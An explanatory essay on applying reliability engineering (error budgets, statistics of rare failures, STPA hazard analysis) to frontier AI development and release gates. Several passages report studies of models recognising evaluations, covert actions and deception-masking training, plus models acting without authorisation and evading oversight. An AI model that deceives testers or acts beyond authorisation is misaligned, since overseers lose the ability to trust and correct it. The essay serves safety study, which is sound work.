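The airline figures come from *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), which compared major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. The correlation between an airline's rate of nonfatal events and its passengers' risk of death was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. These correlations are weak and based on few airlines. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Barnett and Wang claim only that there is no positive correlation.

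Even that may be weaker evidence than it seems, because in the same article they find that the differences in death rates among the seven largest domestic airlines from 1987 to 1996 could easily be due to chance. If an airline's death rate over a few years is mostly chance, no other measurement will correlate with it, however well that measurement tracks the real danger. Their longer comparison is more persuasive, because the two measures moved in opposite directions. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at major US airlines, while the risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level.

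Other research did find a link. In a 2018 study of more than 25,000 US mining establishments, Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore found that sites with more minor injuries were more likely to have a fatal accident, although the shape of the triangle depended on how they sorted injuries by severity. This is plausible for mines, where the same vehicle or falling rock can bruise one worker and kill another. The best reply to Hochstein is therefore that some small failures do predict large ones, and a team has to work out which. For an AI developer, a count of factual errors in a chat application would probably predict a biological attack about as poorly as a count of falls predicted a blowout.

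### Too little experience

A developer could try to avoid this problem by counting only the severe failures. But if there have been none, a clean record supports a surprisingly weak conclusion. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

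(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the data rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. To support a claim that catastrophes happen less than once in 10,000 years, a company would need about 30,000 years without one. Even if the world's power reactors had run for their roughly 20,000 reactor-years without an accident, the record would have supported an upper limit on the accident rate of only about 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year.

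Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to software that controls aircraft, where a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no other information should conclude when software has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t is:

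P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An observer can expect even odds of a billion failure-free hours only after watching the system run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if software fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure would be too few to measure the rate with any precision.

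Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the ones that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure rates of six experimental programs down to the level an aircraft needs. To reach that level in one program, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

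Engineers reply that they have other evidence, such as a simple design, a careful development process and a good record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that this evidence helps only modestly. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). On this basis, a developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe could claim an 11 in 12 chance that the next will also be safe. That is a poor guarantee, and it assumes that the next model resembles the others, although people worry about a new model because of its extra abilities.

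There are exceptions. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli point out that if software receives very few inputs in normal use, a tester can run a lifetime of them quickly. If it receives one input a month and a tester can try ten a second, the million-year test takes 16 days.

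AI models share some of this advantage. A developer can run many copies of a model and test 30,000 requests in a day. If none produces a dangerous answer, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 per request. But a service that handles a million requests a day could stay within this limit and still give 100 dangerous answers a day. The limit also holds only if the test requests are a fair sample of real ones, and someone planning an attack would choose requests carefully and keep trying until one worked. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, raises a similar objection to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. The testers may be less inventive than real attackers, and the inputs a model receives in use may differ from those in testing.

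### When one loss exceeds all the others

An error budget works best when failures are all roughly the same size, because a team can then add them up and compare the total with a limit. Many kinds of loss vary too much for this. Consider a hypothetical company where losses ten times as large are ten times as rare:

| Loss per incident | How often it happens | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
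| $1,000 | 100 times a year | $100,000 |
| $10,000 | 10 times a year | $100,000 |
| $100,000 | Once a year | $100,000 |
| $1 million | Once in 10 years | $100,000 |
| $10 million | Once in 100 years | $100,000 |
| $100 million | Once in 1,000 years | $100,000 |

The company's true average loss is $600,000 a year. But there is a 57% chance that it goes five years without a loss of $1 million or more, in which case it will record losses of around $300,000 a year. If its budget is $500,000, it will appear to have $200,000 to spare each year. If it treated leftover budget as a sign of too much caution, as Google does, it would speed up development. A single $10 million incident would then cost more than six times the total lost over those five years, about $1.5 million, and a $100 million incident would use up 200 years' budget.

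Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. More data improves the estimate of the average only slowly, because half of the average comes from incidents that the company will see rarely or never. If the table continued indefinitely to larger losses, each new row would add another $100,000 to the average, which would grow without limit.

Averages for air safety are unstable too, even though the number of people on board limits how many a crash can kill. Barnett and Wang note that a single crash without survivors can triple an airline's calculated risk. From 1987 to 1996, USAir's figure was about five times as high as that of the other large domestic airlines combined, whereas in the previous decade it had been about one-fifth as high. They think chance explains this better than a real change in safety. They also found that the large airlines' risk appeared to rise between the two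 decades, but that moving 1987 from the second period to the first turned the rise into a fall.

A company can deal with heavy tails by capping its largest possible loss, so that it no longer needs to know how often such a loss would occur. A canary release does this for webmail, and a limit on the size of a trading position does it for a bank. With a cap of $100,000 per incident, only the losses in the table's first three rows would stay the same, and the budget would be meaningful again. This works where the damage depends on how many people or how much money is exposed. It works less well for an AI model that could help someone make a weapon, because one user may be enough to cause severe harm.

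### Losses that nobody can undo

A release freeze begins after a loss. That is soon enough for a game that went offline for half an hour, because the players come back. If the loss is permanent, the freeze can only protect against the next one. If a catastrophe destroys the company or much of society, nobody is left to apply the freeze or benefit from it.

An error budget counts only harm that has already happened, so it misses the accumulating risk of an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing one. A monthly budget would look untouched after every successful release, yet the chance of getting through n releases without a catastrophe is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half by the 69th. Such a risk calls for a fixed total allowance that is never restored, like alpha (the permitted chance of a false positive) in a drug trial.

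AI developers already take some irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights. Freezing new releases does not affect the copies other people have. A budget could reasonably allow many more failures for a model the company can still withdraw than for an identical one whose weights it has published.

People who favor faster development reply that delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a model would help researchers find a treatment a year sooner, delaying the model could mean that patients die before the treatment arrives. This is a serious argument against freezing development over every permanent injury, and regulators who approve drugs face the same choice. The argument is weaker for the largest harms, because a company that delays a model by a year can still release it later, knowing more about what it can do, but can't undo a catastrophe.

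### Errors in the estimate

A risk budget avoids the problem of freezing too late, but the smaller the estimated risk, the more it matters whether the estimate is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

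P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second half of the formula comes to one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. The table shows how the result changes with other guesses.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall chance of catastrophe |
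|---|---|---|
| None | Does not matter | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. They divide possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. The risk assessments for Japan's nuclear plants that left out tsunamis had inadequate models, and JPMorgan's value-at-risk spreadsheet had a calculation error. Such mistakes are common. Ord and colleagues also cite hospital studies in which 1% to 2% of doses were wrong, and audits that found errors in roughly 88% of spreadsheets.

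The same reasoning applies to larger risks, but the effect is smaller. Suppose a nuclear operator calculates that a repair adds the permitted 1 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The combined risk is then about 2 in 100,000, half of which comes from the possible mistake. The same correction would hardly change a risk of 10%.

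Very small probability estimates are therefore suspect. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which discusses whether courts should examine the dangers of physics experiments, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The figure may follow correctly from the theory, but the chance that the theory is inadequate must be far greater, because nobody's reasoning is that reliable.

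Ord and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty could lower the estimate of a moderate risk as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. A harder objection is that nobody knows the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, so a critic can raise the overall estimate by guessing high. The formula doesn't provide that number, but it does show that the disagreement is about that number and that refining the original calculation will not help.

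The best way to reduce this kind of error is to find a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Real arguments are seldom fully independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, in the hope that they would make different mistakes, but the programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two safety analyses by people with the same training, using the same test results, probably share mistakes in the same way.

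### Hidden failures in AI models

Joe Rogero worked in reliability engineering at ExxonMobil before joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of AI that surpasses people. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from December 2025, he applies the distinction between evident and hidden failures from his old job. An evident failure becomes apparent in normal operation, like a flat tire on a moving car, while a hidden failure goes unnoticed, like a flat spare that the driver discovers only after another tire has failed.

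An error budget covers only evident failures. Engineers find hidden ones by testing equipment before they need it, and a simple formula gives the result:

share of time broken without anyone knowing ≈ failure rate × time between tests / 2

If an emergency valve fails about once in ten years and engineers test it once a year, it is broken without anyone knowing about 5% of the time. With monthly tests, this falls to about 0.4%. AI developers can test their safeguards the same way, for instance by planting fake misbehavior to check whether their monitoring detects it.

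The model itself is harder to test this way than a valve, because it may behave differently when somebody is checking it. Rogero worries particularly about developers who train models to pass tests for deception. That training may make a model more honest, or just better at passing the tests while it deceives people elsewhere. The developers' measurements would improve in both cases, but in the second an evident failure would have become a hidden one.

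Research from 2025 gives some support to this concern. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test, and experiments that changed this awareness showed that it was partly responsible for the good behavior. It is therefore uncertain how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

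The statistics also become weaker when models recognize tests. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. If a developer runs 30,000 tests without a failure, only 3,000 provide any information about behavior in normal use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognizes every test, the developer learns nothing about how often it misbehaves when it thinks nobody is testing. Developers can make tests more realistic and examine samples of real use. A model that recognizes a test may behave just as it would otherwise, so recognition alone is not evidence of deception. Both studies used models from 2025, so they cannot show how well current models recognize tests.

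*Residual risk*, the risk that remains after a company has applied its safeguards, is hard to estimate without reliable test results. Rogero describes such estimates as standard information for decision-makers in mature industries, but in December 2025 he knew of no major AI developer that had published anything close to a concrete one. For comparison, he recounts that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, decided he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than 3 in 1,000,000. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

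Rogero acknowledges that the comparison is rough, because the survey covered the whole field and Compton's limit applied to one test. He thinks extinction is very likely, and many researchers disagree. His narrower complaint is harder to dismiss, because a risk budget needs a limit and an estimate to compare with it, and a developer that publishes neither can't show that it has stayed within budget. A developer could fairly answer that any figure would be little better than a guess, and that a precise number might make people overconfident. It could instead publish a range and its most important assumptions, so that outsiders could see where they disagree.

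### Counting near misses

The most promising way to address several of these problems is to count near misses and other precursors, which are events in which some of the steps leading to a disaster occur. Precursors are more common than disasters and can reveal a danger while there is still time to act. Hochstein also recommends paying attention to near misses, but he prefers to have engineers investigate each one.

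Since 1979, the NRC has counted precursors at US nuclear plants, which are events that its analysts estimate had at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only its thin inner lining. The lining had held and the reactor had been running normally, but the NRC later put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

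Analysts can use precursors to estimate the accident rate even when there have been no accidents. Suppose a group of plants runs for 1,000 reactor-years and has 20 precursors, each with an average 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to core damage. The expected number of accidents is 20 / 2,000, or 0.01, which is a rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The rule of three would have given only an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The extra precision comes from knowing how a precursor leads to an accident, so if the analysts misunderstand that path, the estimate will be wrong in the way Ord and colleagues describe.

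A company therefore has to know how a disaster could develop before it can decide which events to count. On an oil rig this is fairly clear. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggested tracking how quickly crews respond to kicks and whether companies check safety equipment on time. An AI developer might count cases where a safeguard blocked an agent's attempt to get around a restriction, or where staff found a safeguard switched off. But a company would have no events to count for a danger that nobody has thought of.

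The company must also investigate precursors with safety in mind and pass on what it learns. After the March 8 kick, BP looked only at the geology, to lose less drilling time, according to slides from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. In December 2009, a Transocean crew in the North Sea had also responded late to a kick. Oil and gas reached the rig floor but did not catch fire. Transocean wrote an advisory about it that never reached the Deepwater Horizon. The commission that President Obama appointed to investigate thought that "events at Macondo may have unfolded very differently" if the Deepwater Horizon crew had known of the earlier incident and trained for it, as quoted in OEDigital's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission*.

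Finally, a budget can discourage people from reporting events that did no harm. If each near miss uses up part of an allowance, and releases freeze when the allowance runs out, a team that wants to launch can stay within the limit by reporting less. A web server logs failed requests automatically, but often the only people who know about a near miss are those whose release it would delay.

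## Hazard analysis where no loss is acceptable

Google's engineers now think error budgets are the wrong tool for certain losses. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) wrote in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that error budgets worked well when Google's products were mostly simple web services, but that some products now have losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and data loss. They call these "error budgets of zero". This is compatible with Treynor Sloss's earlier case against 100% reliability, which was about failures that users can hardly notice.

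A budget of zero gives a team almost no guidance on how fast to release, because the team may release as much as it likes until the first loss and must then stop. In the 2025 Google podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Jeffrey Snover recalls that Treynor Sloss asked him to find a way to balance reliability and innovation without incurring the loss first. Google turned to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering.

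### Accidents as a problem of control

STPA is based on STAMP, an accident model that Nancy Leveson of MIT developed in the early 2000s. Older methods mostly identify components that could fail. STAMP also covers accidents in which every component works as its designers intended.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The movement of the ferries triggered the devices, and the ferries could not unload until tow trucks arrived. More reliable ferries or anti-theft devices would not have helped.

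Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. Falzone and Treynor Sloss list four conditions for control, which Leveson adapted from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. An error budget can serve as an illustration:

| Condition | What the controller needs | In an error budget |
|---|---|---|
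| Goal | Something to achieve or maintain | Keep the service within its SLO |
| Action | A way to affect the process | Freeze releases |
| Model | An idea of how the process behaves | Recent failures are a guide to future ones |
| Observation | A way to find out the state of the process | The SLI |

When harm is rare and severe, a company can still name the loss it wants to avoid and stop releasing. The other two conditions may not hold, because there may be no failures to observe and small failures may not predict a large one.

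### The four steps of STPA

*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), a conference workshop by Google staff, teaches the method using the familiar decision of whether an on-call engineer should roll back a faulty release.

Analysts list the losses they cannot accept, such as injury, lost revenue or a breach of the law, without mentioning causes. They then list the hazard states that could lead to those losses. Here the hazard is that the service is returning errors.

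**Analysts draw the loops of control and feedback.** The engineer is the controller, the service is the process, and rolling back is the control action. The feedback consists of error reports, the timeline of recent releases and customer complaints.

**List the unsafe control actions.** An action can be unsafe in four ways:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take a necessary action | The engineer does not roll back while the service is returning errors |
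| The controller takes an action that creates a hazard | The engineer restores a version that no longer works with the rest of the system |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | The engineer rolls back long after the errors began |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The engineer keeps the old version running after it starts returning errors too |

**Find the scenarios.** For each unsafe action, analysts go around the loop and ask how it could come about. Suppose the service is returning errors and the old version does not come back:

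| Where the loop breaks | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| The controller | Two teams share on-call duty, and each expects the other to respond |
| The feedback | The alert goes to the wrong group |
| The path from controller to process | Another rollout is under way and blocks the rollback |
| The process | The old version depends on a service that somebody has since switched off |

Any of these could be true for months without causing a failed request, because they matter only when somebody needs to roll back. A team that relies on canary releases and quick rollback would want to know about them beforehand.

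### A quota cut that nobody saw coming

Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate the method with an outage at Google in 2021. Google gives many of its internal programs a quota, a limit on the computing resources they may use. An automatic tool reduces any quota that a program consistently underuses. The reduction is an unsafe control action if it leaves the program with less than it needs.

Engineers had concentrated on how the tool calculated new quotas. They understood less about the usage figures it received, which came from several data collectors through complicated logic. In 2021 the tool received an incorrect figure for a critical service and, working as designed, calculated a quota far below the service's actual usage.

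As a safeguard, Google delayed the quota reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in if the new quota was wrong. But the system didn't notify anyone of the pending change. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

The system was in a hazard state for that whole period. The service still had all the resources it needed, so the pending cut caused no failed requests and used none of the error budget. A burn-rate alert could have gone off only after the cut took effect. An alert about the pending cut would have given the engineers weeks to act. But they would have needed to check the cut against a separate measurement of usage, because the tool's own figure made it look reasonable.

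Google's outage of December 14, 2020 followed a similar course. According to Google's report, quoted by SecurityWeek, a change in October left parts of an old quota system reporting zero usage for the service that identifies users. When a grace period expired, automated systems cut the service's quota. Google had checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover a reported usage of zero. The outage lasted 47 minutes, according to IT World Canada. An SLO of 99.9% over 30 days permits about 43 minutes of complete outage, so the fault could have used up a month's error budget in under an hour, after using none for at least six weeks.

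Hazard states can therefore give earlier warning than failures do, but engineers have to know which ones to look for. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, recommends monitoring the assumptions on which a safe design depends. Chemical plants commonly track leaks as a warning sign, but she argues that leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades. In the 2021 case, Google's safeguard relied on the assumption that somebody would see each pending cut. Engineers could have tested that assumption on any day of those several weeks.

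### Evidence that it works

Falzone and Treynor Sloss of Google write that analyses of some of the company's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios, which Google could address before they caused an outage.

The most detailed example is a system for copying road closures from an outside supplier to Google Maps. The design compared each new file of closures with the previous file and sent any differences to the map. It assumed that the previous file always matched the map. If an attempt to add a closure on 25th Street failed, the next file would also contain that closure, so the comparison would find no difference and the system would never try again. Drivers would then get directions down a closed street.

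Reviewers had already approved this design. On the podcast, Theo Klein says five engineers then spent about 27 hours on STPA. They examined roughly a fifth of the system's control structure and found seven design flaws. The 27 hours included fixing the flaws, which required only rewriting a document, since nobody had built the system yet. Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing them later would have taken months.

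All of these figures come from people who promote the method inside Google, and Klein describes himself as a convert. A scenario is a way a loss could happen, and nobody knows how many of the hundreds would have happened. None of these accounts compares outages in the systems Google analyzed with outages in similar systems it didn't analyze. Google first used STPA in 2020, and a dormant flaw in a quota check still caused its global outage in June 2025. That outage would count against the method only if Google had analyzed that system beforehand.

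Outside Google, the strongest claims for STPA come from its developers. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison STPA had found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. In 2026, Leveson wrote more cautiously that scientific comparisons with traditional tools "are beginning".

Independent work supports part of the claim. Teikari, who reviewed STPA for Finland's VTT research centre in 2014, reported that in some systems it had found faults that traditional methods ignored. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had students compare STPA with two older methods, fault trees and failure modes analysis. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took beginners longer. STPA therefore plausibly finds more problems, but it is less clear that it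 is cheaper. Neither result shows how many accidents it prevents.

### Constraints without a pace

STPA produces constraints, such as "the tool must not cut a quota below what the service uses". Such a constraint applies equally to a team that releases once a month and one that releases 50 times a day, so it does not help either team choose its pace. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce these constraints rather than by the probability of failure. This definition avoids relying on estimates that may be badly wrong, but it leaves no number to compare with a limit.

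Google does not require a team to enforce all of the constraints before launching, although a team could use them as a release gate in this way. Snover says MIT's approach is close to absolutist because it was meant for systems like nuclear plants, where engineers have to deal with every scenario, and that this doesn't work for commercial software. Klein says his colleagues rarely finish an analysis and usually stop after about 20% because they have already found so much to fix. They choose what to fix partly by the number of ways a scenario could occur, but mainly by the cost of preventing it.

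Google allows no budget for the loss, but it limits what it will spend on preventing it, so some risk remains and speed still trades off against safety. Other industries state the remaining risk openly. NASA regards the death of a crew as a disaster, yet, as MIRI notes, it sets the threshold for a single crewed mission at a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew. A company that declares a budget of zero without estimating the remaining risk may be accepting more risk than it realizes.

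The method also depends on people being able to describe what the system should do and which outcomes would be losses. According to Snover, the second most common problem that Google's analysts find, after broken feedback, is that nobody can tell them what the system's goal is.

### Whether this carries over to advanced AI

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that nobody can write such a description for advanced AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, previously worked as a physicist at an engineering company where colleagues built parts for nuclear missiles and a solar probe. He was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticized people worried about extinction for rejecting other fields' safety practices. Achiam wanted hundreds of pages specifying how AI should behave in various applications, with acceptable error tolerances.

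Byrnes says his colleagues knew exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions. They used models to predict its performance from the properties of its parts, and compared the predictions with detailed measurements from many tests, so that a mismatch would reveal anything they had overlooked.

Byrnes then imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that founds and runs an innovative company by itself. Nobody could specify in advance what it should do on a given day, just as nobody in 1994 could have told Jeff Bezos how to run a cloud computing business. The AGI would be valuable because it worked this out for itself. Byrnes still thinks established high-reliability engineering practices are the bare minimum. An AGI would have to behave well the first time it had a chance to seize power irreversibly, as the solar probe had to work the first time it entered the sun's corona. But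 he thinks nobody knows how to apply those practices to an AGI.

One reply to the essay recommends STAMP and STPA because engineers would only need to specify what an AI must not do. They would name the unwanted outcomes and the states in which those outcomes become possible, without describing every correct action. Byrnes had already argued that a capable AI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI follows the spirit instead, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages, but he thinks nobody knows how to make an AI do that reliably.

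This is a strong argument against relying on a written specification, but it is weaker against STPA, which does not assume that a controlled process will obey. Analysts can ask how an AI agent might obtain a password it should not have, or why an alert about the agent might reach nobody, without knowing what business plan it will invent. A greater difficulty is that control requires a model of how the AI behaves and truthful feedback about its state, and an AI that recognizes tests can make that feedback misleading.

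Another reply is to aim for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. The results are valid for the track, but engineers can apply them to other conditions only if they understand the car well enough to predict how it will behave there. He expects the gap between testing and use to be very large for an AGI, even if AI improves gradually.

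Troynikov proposes working with the physical properties that engineers do understand, such as the computing power and electricity an AI consumes. Engineers could build a switch, isolated from any network, that cuts power to a data center. This is the most practical of the suggestions because the switch is much simpler than the AI and could be tested thoroughly. It satisfies the action condition, but somebody still has to recognize when to use it, and it would not stop copies running elsewhere.

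Byrnes's argument is mainly about AI much more capable and independent than current chat applications, for which developers already write long behavioral specifications. One commenter points out that these specifications have worked fairly well so far, which may explain why many people at AI companies find his conclusion counterintuitive. For current systems, STPA could help a developer find missing alerts and broken shutdown procedures with modest effort. It becomes less dependable as more of the danger comes from the model's own choices.

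## Release gates and pauses at frontier AI developers

Hazard analysis lists what a developer's systems must not do, but it doesn't provide a rule for when to stop building or releasing them. For that, most frontier AI developers use release gates based on what a model can do. The developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and tests new models for it. A model with that ability has reached a capability threshold, and the developer has said it will add stronger safeguards before going further. In principle, this mechanism is proactive because it can halt development or release before anyone gets hurt.

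METR, an organization that tests AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The policies typically call for tests during training, before release and after release.

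### How the gates work

The table compares the gates at three developers. In February 2026, Anthropic fully rewrote the version shown here. The new version is built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports and weakens the company's earlier pledge to pause.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 |
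| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | The same as Anthropic, plus harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) |
| What crossing a threshold requires | At "High", safeguards before release. At "Critical", safeguards during development too | Stronger security and release safeguards, specified for each threshold | A plan for reducing the risk |
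| Who decides | The company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The company, with high-risk cases going to its board and a trust that elects some directors | Internal safety councils |
| Includes conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries on who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. As in Google's example error budget policy, the people who make the final decision also want the product to ship.

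OpenAI restricts release more tightly as a model passes two thresholds for biology, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice trying to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without human involvement.

The tests measure stand-ins for these abilities, so staff have to interpret the results. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet laws in California and the European Union, a low score can help rule a threshold out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it. Staff then look at other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. If they still can't rule the threshold out, OpenAI has in the past treated the model as having crossed it. This puts the burden of proof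 on whoever wants to go ahead, which seems right when a test may miss an ability. When OpenAI published the newer document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

Both of OpenAI's gates apply most fully to public release. The newer framework's risk assessments cover released models, but they cover models used internally only "in some cases." The danger with internal use is that a model gets around oversight. The older framework requires security controls while a High model is in development, but the full set of safeguards only before release. OpenAI could therefore work with a High model for months under weaker protections than the released version would have.

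The thresholds are also based on what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. A very capable model that respects its instructions may be safer than a weaker one that ignores them. OpenAI has risk tiers for loss of control, but it calls them exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself. Most of the pauses in 2026 followed events in which a model did something nobody had authorized.

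### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed assessment of these documents, found them too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do. It scored twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, rating each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored the fourth, and two more checked all 780 scores.

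| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best text from any company on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

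As the last row shows, a company could score three times the median by copying commitments that its competitors have already published, so the young science does not fully explain the low scores. The gap is widest in governance, which needs no new science. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

Some of the weaknesses directly affect whether a gate will stop a release. Many companies write that they "may consider" pausing, and they often don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they will accept. They scored almost nothing on looking for kinds of danger that are not already on their lists, so a gate that works well against known dangers may still miss others.

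Stelling and colleagues based the percentages on what companies wrote, not on how safe they are, and a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. A threshold earns credit even if the company has set it too high to catch anything. Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study. The researchers' organization, SaferAI, had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the study scored.

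Vague wording matters more now that some of these documents have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but a commitment only to consider an action is hard to violate.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work at least seven times in 2026. Two stages of model training appear in the table. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

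| Case | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
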